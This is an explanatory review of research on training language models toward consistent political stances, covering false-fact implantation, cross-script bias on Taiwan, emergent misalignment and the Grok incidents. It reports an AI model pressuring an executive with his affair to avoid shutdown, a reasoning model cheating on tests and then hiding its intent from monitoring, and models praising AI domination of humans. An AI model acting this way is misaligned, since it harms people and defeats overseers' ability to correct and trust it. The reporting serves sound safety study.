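The headline scores are valid only if the two subjects in each pair deserve matching treatment. That is plausible for Obama and Reagan, who were both two-term presidents, but less so for the pair of empathy and logic. It is wrong for the pair of "systemic racism" on the left and "rugged individualism" on the right, where the prompts ask for arguments that each is good. The left uses the concept of systemic racism to condemn something, so a model that defends it is hardly favouring the left. Even in well-matched pairs, the facts may differ. If one politician has been convicted of fraud and the other has not, an accurate model should criticise them differently, and the judge may mark it down for that.

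Training uses the anchors instead of the pairs, and assumes that the midpoint between them is balanced. If the left anchor is three steps from the centre and the right anchor only one, the midpoint is one step to the left. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model would inherit such an asymmetry. They checked anchors from four models and found 97.6% of Gemini's anchor pairs usable, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. But they checked whether the anchors leaned in the intended directions and differed clearly, not whether they were equally far from the centre. Even an accurate midpoint would be relative to American politics, and it need not match the evidence or majority opinion. The researchers suggest that developers could instead aim for the preferences of a representative citizens' assembly.

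The method uses no human labels, so it also depends on model judges' ability to recognise slant. Phan and colleagues had four models from different companies score the results. The trained model ranked first on average under every judge, which makes it unlikely that it only learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. Its sentiment score ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the judge, so the ranking is more reliable than the score itself. The four judges were trained on similar text and may also share a political lean, which their agreement would not reveal. Ratings by people from both parties would be a better check.

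The method trains symmetry of treatment, not logical consistency. The judge scores each answer alone, against a rubric or a pair of anchors, so the reward does not penalise a model for supporting a gun ban in one conversation and opposing it in another. On half of the training prompts, the method even rewards a model for explaining to one user how good a position is and to another how bad it is. If the model presents both explanations as its own view, successful training makes it contradict itself more fluently.

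### Who supplies the rules, and what they cost

Every method here depends on a judgment about which answers belong together. Calanzone and colleagues need a list of rules, Irpan and colleagues need pairs of prompts that deserve the same answer, and Phan and colleagues need a notion of left and right. Akyürek and colleagues let the model find its own implications, but its mistakes then become training data. With contested questions, people often disagree about the rules themselves. For example, a developer might add "incitement is speech" to the list as a definition, but accepting it settles much of the argument over whether the state may punish incitement.

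A rule also doesn't specify what should change when a model breaks it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the rule it states correctly predicts its own behaviour. If a model's stated rule is to refuse a certain kind of request but it complies, training can remove the mismatch by making it refuse or by making it state a looser rule. Either change makes the model consistent, so a developer who cares which one results has to add another reward.

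Large sets of statements take a lot of computation to handle, because each statement can be true or false and n statements therefore have 2^n combinations. Checking one combination against a list of rules is quick, but the constraint loss adds up the probabilities of all the permitted combinations, and finding the best repair means searching through them. At a billion combinations per second, a computer would take 13 days to go through the roughly 10^15 combinations of fifty statements, and some 40 trillion years for a hundred statements. A widely used assistant answers far more than a hundred related questions. Calanzone and colleagues avoid most of this work by converting each rule into a compact calculation that reuses shared parts, which takes about 2.5 milliseconds per rule. However, their rules connect only a few statements at a time, and no known shortcut is fast for every set of rules.

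A consistent set of answers can still be false. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use their method to train a model on false facts that support one another, which would make its misinformation more convincing. Calanzone and colleagues warn that someone could train a model on invalid rules to steer it toward chosen conclusions.

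## How far a trained change reaches

Fine-tuning adjusts parameters that all of a model's answers share, so training one answer can leave contradictory answers in place or change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Suppose a developer trains a model to say that the state should never punish incitement, and the model gives that answer in every wording the developer tries. The model may still recommend a prison sentence for incitement when a user asks it to help draft a criminal code, or give its old answer in Korean. Its manner may also change on subjects unrelated to speech.

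### What follows from an implanted fact

Researchers have studied this mainly with facts, because people can agree on what follows from a fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of methods that overwrite a single fact in a model's parameters. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also call Jack the brother of Johnny's daughter, Lily-Rose. Across about 5,000 edits, the methods did not consistently update such related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

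Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, whether it defends the fact under challenge, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles that for things it already knew. They gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods: putting the fact in a persuasive system prompt, editing the model's parameters directly, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true.

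One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether it had spread, the researchers asked for a program to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Direct edits rarely affected these answers. System prompts did, but the model often dropped the false fact when another model argued against it. Fine-tuning on documents worked best. Most false facts taught this way spread to related tasks, and the model kept them through several rounds of argument and after an explicit warning that its training had included something false.

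False claims that contradict basic science were more fragile. After training on documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square), the model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the same law, it identified the law as false. The training had added the false answer without removing the correct one, and the type of task determined which one the model gave.

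Longer reasoning did not resolve such conflicts. Slocum and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and instructed it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. This made almost no difference to how often it gave the implanted answer. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

Tests on smaller models show in more detail what spreads. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the document method to two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used a probe of each model's internal activity to estimate the probability the model assigned to a claim. For each false fact, the post tested 20 claims that the fact would make more likely, along with their negations. The table gives the average change in probability.

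| False fact | Model | The fact itself | Related claims | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In a coherent model, a rise in the estimates for the related claims would come with a matching fall for their negations. None of the six rows has that pattern. With the cake instructions, the larger model accepted the false fact much more readily but hardly changed its estimates for the related claims. A probe's output only roughly indicates what a model would say, and 20 claims is a small sample, but the results fit the mixed results from the larger model.

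All of these experiments implanted isolated facts, and Slocum and colleagues note that they did not study normative beliefs. A stance on punishing incitement might spread less than a fact, because people disagree about what it implies, or it might spread more easily, because the model has no firm contrary knowledge to displace.

### The same sentence in two scripts

A trained change may also fail to carry over from one language to another. The clearest evidence comes from *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), which changed the script of statements about Taiwan but kept the words the same. It converted them character by character between Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China. It also asked about the statements in English.

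Ko tested two open-weight models, Bolt from the American company NVIDIA and a Qwen model from China. Each came in its original form and in a version that someone else had altered to remove its refusals. People often choose such "uncensored" versions in the hope of getting answers free of political control. Each test item paired a statement that fits the position of Taiwan's government with one that fits Beijing's, and its score was

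score = P(yes to Taipei's statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement)

A model that always accepts Taipei's statement and rejects Beijing's scores 1, and one that does the reverse scores −1. The table gives averages over 16 pairs about sovereignty.

| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Bolt, refusals removed | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
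| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, refusals removed | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

All four versions moved towards Beijing's position in Simplified characters. On similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, every version scored at least 0.92 in both scripts and in English, so the models were not simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese.

Responses to individual statements varied more across languages than the averages did. The original Bolt affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China with probability 0.91 in Simplified Chinese, 0.06 in Traditional Chinese and 0.03 in English. If one user asked in Simplified Chinese and another in English, they would get opposite answers about 89% of the time. Removing the refusals did not help. When Ko asked the version without refusals directly whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, the probability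 of yes was 1.00 in Simplified Chinese and 0.02 in English.

The original Bolt almost never refused these questions, and the altered version mainly answered yes more often to both sides' statements. Qwen changed more. The original refused 23 of 27 requests about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the altered version refused none. The altered version also moved towards Taipei's position overall, but it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with probability 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. Training produces refusals and stances separately, so removing one can leave the other in place.

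Ko suggests that a model can use the script to infer where a text probably comes from. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, 14.5% of the Simplified documents that mention Taiwan used terms typical of Beijing's position, compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. A model that learned to continue text in each script would pick up that difference without anyone intending it. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the sample was not the training data of either model. According to its documentation, NVIDIA tested Bolt for unwanted bias only in English, where the gap could not have appeared.

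Two changes to the prompt had a large effect. Calling the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead of "Taiwan" cut the original Bolt's probability of affirming Beijing's claim in Simplified Chinese from 0.91 to 0.23. A four-sentence system prompt stating Taipei's position raised the altered Qwen's scores to between 0.93 and 0.97 and nearly eliminated the difference between scripts. That test was easy because the prompt contained the answers, but the altered Qwen's answers about 1989, which the prompt did not mention, also moved away from Beijing's version.

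The scoring reflects the position of a member of Taiwan's legislature, as it did in Ko's earlier comparison of Chinese and English, but the gap between scripts does not depend on which side is right. Ko also ran heavily compressed copies of the models, which may behave somewhat differently from the full versions.

### Stances that are easy to shift

Training changes some stances more than others. In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) gave 12 models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test, first alone, then with an argument in favour, then with an argument against. They classed a model's stance on a topic as stable if the arguments did not change it. Stability in this sense means resistance to argument, which differs from stability across wordings and samples.

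Firmness varied widely by topic within a single model. Left-leaning models took right-wing stances on 27.6% of topics, and some of those stances were firm. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on about 2,000 right-leaning preference examples from *PoliTune*. This training turned loosely held left-wing stances into firm right-wing ones about 58% of the time, but reversed firm left-wing stances much less often.

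The paper gives no figure for how much less often this happens, so the difference is hard to judge. It reports that three models were "faithful" to their firm stances on 53% to 84% of topics, but its definition of faithful also covers a loose left-wing stance that became a firm right-wing one. A better guide is the number of topics, out of 19, on which a model went from a firm stance on one side to a firm stance on the other after training: one for Llama 2 13B, two for Llama 3.1 8B and six for Llama 2 7B. Training can therefore reverse even firm stances, but three models from two generations of one family are a small sample.

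Kabir and colleagues also checked whether a model's uncertainty predicts which stances are loose. They sampled 20 answers to each statement and measured how much the meaning varied. When they compared a loose stance with a firm one, the loose one varied more 54% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A developer could use this measure as a rough warning of which answers further training might change.

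In the LessWrong experiments, by contrast, factual claims that the models had rated close to certainly true or certainly false moved more than those rated near 0.5. This is partly arithmetic, since a claim rated 0.95 has little room to rise and one rated 0.05 has plenty. Unrelated claims did not show the same pattern, so arithmetic may not be the whole explanation. High confidence in an answer and resistance to retraining appear to be separate properties.

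### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

One worrying side effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). None of the examples concerned politics or morals. Yet when asked open questions on other subjects, the model sometimes praised the idea of AIs enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original GPT-4o never did.

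In a comparison, the training used the same flawed code, but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This training did not cause the broad misbehaviour, so the flaws alone were not enough to produce it. A likely explanation is that a model learns what sort of character would give such an answer, and secretly giving someone dangerous code suggests a malicious one.

Later work supports this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice in areas such as health and car maintenance. They traced much of it to a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters, and found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, describes an experiment in which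 researchers trained a model only on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film.

These results bear on Elon Musk's warning that forcing an AI to assert falsehoods could drive it "insane", because they show that training on bad answers in one area can cause harm in others. But the models took on a recognisable character, and in the Terminator case a fairly coherent one, whereas the argument about incompatible axioms predicts that they would draw arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction. Betley and colleagues did find that their models behaved inconsistently, well on many questions and badly on others.

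Training on falsehoods seems to do less damage when they show no apparent malice. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of a small Qwen model, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They then asked the copies whether various things were real, including some they had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. On average, the copies gave an invented thing a 0.34 probability of being real, up from 0.01 before training. They became more gullible about unfamiliar names, but they still recognised real things as real and usually recognised famous fictions such as Hogwarts as fictional. Another model, trained on about a thousand facts, each with a label in the prompt, gave invented things a probability of only 0.12. Its training also included true facts and ordinary conversations, so the labels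 may not fully explain the lower figure. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, none of the trained models did measurably worse than the original.

The LessWrong post reports a related effect. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a false fact, the probe's average gap between obviously true and obviously false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary mathematics problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so some of the change may come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text.

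One result goes against the prediction. Sutradhar and Roger placed a larger Qwen model in a simulated office, where it learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The original model used the affair to pressure the executive in 121 of 240 runs. After extensive training to accept false facts from its prompt, it did so in 33. They did not design the experiment to explain this drop, and the training might have lowered the rate for reasons unrelated to falsehood. The result is still hard to reconcile with a general rule that teaching a model falsehoods makes it dangerous.

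### Grok in July 2025

Grok's antisemitic posts are the best-known real case of an attempt to change a chatbot's politics going wrong. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's system prompt to tell it to treat media viewpoints as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that on 8 July Grok made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening, Grok reversed its stance, calling the posts an unacceptable error and condemning Nazism unequivocally.

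The order of events suggests that the new instruction contributed, but it was probably not the only cause. Experts Czopek consulted also pointed to Grok's training data, which included posts from the social network X. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. That would make the episode partly sycophancy, since users had invited some of the worst posts.

The Grok episode is weak support for Musk's prediction about political correctness. The instruction pushed Grok away from political correctness and did not require it to hold incompatible axioms or to say anything it had learned was false. The posts also followed the familiar pattern of extremist accounts on X. The episode is better evidence that a short instruction can bring out a character already in the training data.

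A clearer example of how far an instruction can spread came two months earlier, in May 2025, when Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A system prompt accompanies every message, so an instruction meant for one subject can affect replies on any subject. One of Grok's off-topic replies was still coherent, calling the claim highly debated and adding that South African courts had rejected it.

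DeepSeek-R1, which gives stock official statements, is closer to what Musk described. It remained good at mathematics and science, as did the small Qwen model that Naseh and colleagues trained to copy the habit. But test scores in those subjects would not reveal malice. A direct test would be to train one model on political claims that contradict its other answers and another on claims that agree with them, then compare how the two behave elsewhere.

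### Whether the market favours accuracy

The philosopher Dan Williams sees Grok as evidence that ideological control of chatbots is hard to sustain. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's summary of his argument, Musk can post misinformation to admirers on social media with few consequences, but a chatbot has to serve a huge and politically diverse public, which will abandon it if its information is unreliable. Williams also thinks it is very difficult to build a highly capable system that is trustworthy on most subjects but spreads conspiracy theories on others.

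Grok's record gives this some support. After the July posts, xAI withdrew the changes, apologised and deleted Grok's replies from that period. Williams also cites a study in which Grok, when it could search the web, rated posts on X similarly to professional fact-checkers. It flagged posts by Republicans as misinformation more often than posts by Democrats, which would be unexpected if Musk had succeeded in making Grok reflect his politics.

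The argument works best for falsehoods that many users notice and object to. Few customers choose a coding assistant for how it answers questions about Tiananmen Square, so a company can restrict a handful of topics without losing much business, and a government can require it to. DeepSeek's success with R1 illustrates this. The experiments with implanted facts also count against Williams's technical claim, at least for isolated falsehoods, because the models kept their scores on general tests. A whole network of conspiracy theories might be harder to combine with accurate answers on other subjects, since it would conflict with far more of what a model has learned.

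Commercial pressure can also reduce accuracy. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and customers may too, so companies have a reason to flatter each side. On questions of value, there may be no accurate answer for the market to reward. Williams concedes that the present situation may be temporary.

### Changing words without changing conduct

Training can also change what a model says about its behaviour while leaving the behaviour largely unchanged. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found this in a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making code pass its tests without solving the problem. The model often stated its plan to cheat in its written reasoning, so the researchers penalised reasoning that showed this intent. After enough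 of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed its plan. The researchers advise against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

Sutradhar and Roger took a similar risk when they tried to train a model to treat any fact inside a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. The model kept writing phrases such as "the provided facts state that", so they rewarded it for using the fact without naming the source, even in its reasoning. It named the source less often afterwards, but they warn that it may simply have learned not to mention the source.

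To check, they looked for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity. These signs were common when the original model read a false fact and almost absent in the trained models, which suggests that training changed more than the wording. The belief was still not very secure. When a user objected twice, the rewarded model held on to the fact in 55% of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original model.

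Political training carries the same risk. If a developer penalises a model for stating political opinions, the model may stop stating them but still favour one side in the facts it selects or the objections it raises. A test that counts stated opinions would record an improvement. Pradhan and colleagues' measure of influence on advice would be more likely to detect the problem, because it scores which side a reply supports even when the reply states no opinion.

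### Teaching reasons

A trained change seems to spread further when the training data is varied than when it is repetitive. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of their documents was a major reason why implanted facts spread to new tasks, and that paraphrasing a description of the fact worked less well. Sutradhar and Roger saw a similar pattern when they trained models to accept whatever fact the prompt supplied. Increasing the number of documents about each fact from 100 to 500 raised the success rate on new facts only from 28% to 32%. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of facts from 100 to 10,000 raised it from 65% to 86%.

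To teach models the reasons for good behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a different task from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits, so the test alone would have overstated the change.

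The same approach might help with contested questions if developers taught the reasons for a way of answering instead of the answers themselves. For example, a model could learn why it should state which definition of "country" it is using and apply that definition to both Taiwan and Somaliland. The developer would not have to decide which definition is right. But teaching the reasons for a particular stance would mean teaching one side's case.

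Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two assessments are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also saw training fail to carry over when it closely resembled the test. A developer who trains a model to handle free speech consistently would therefore need to test it on tasks, languages and disputes that the training left out.
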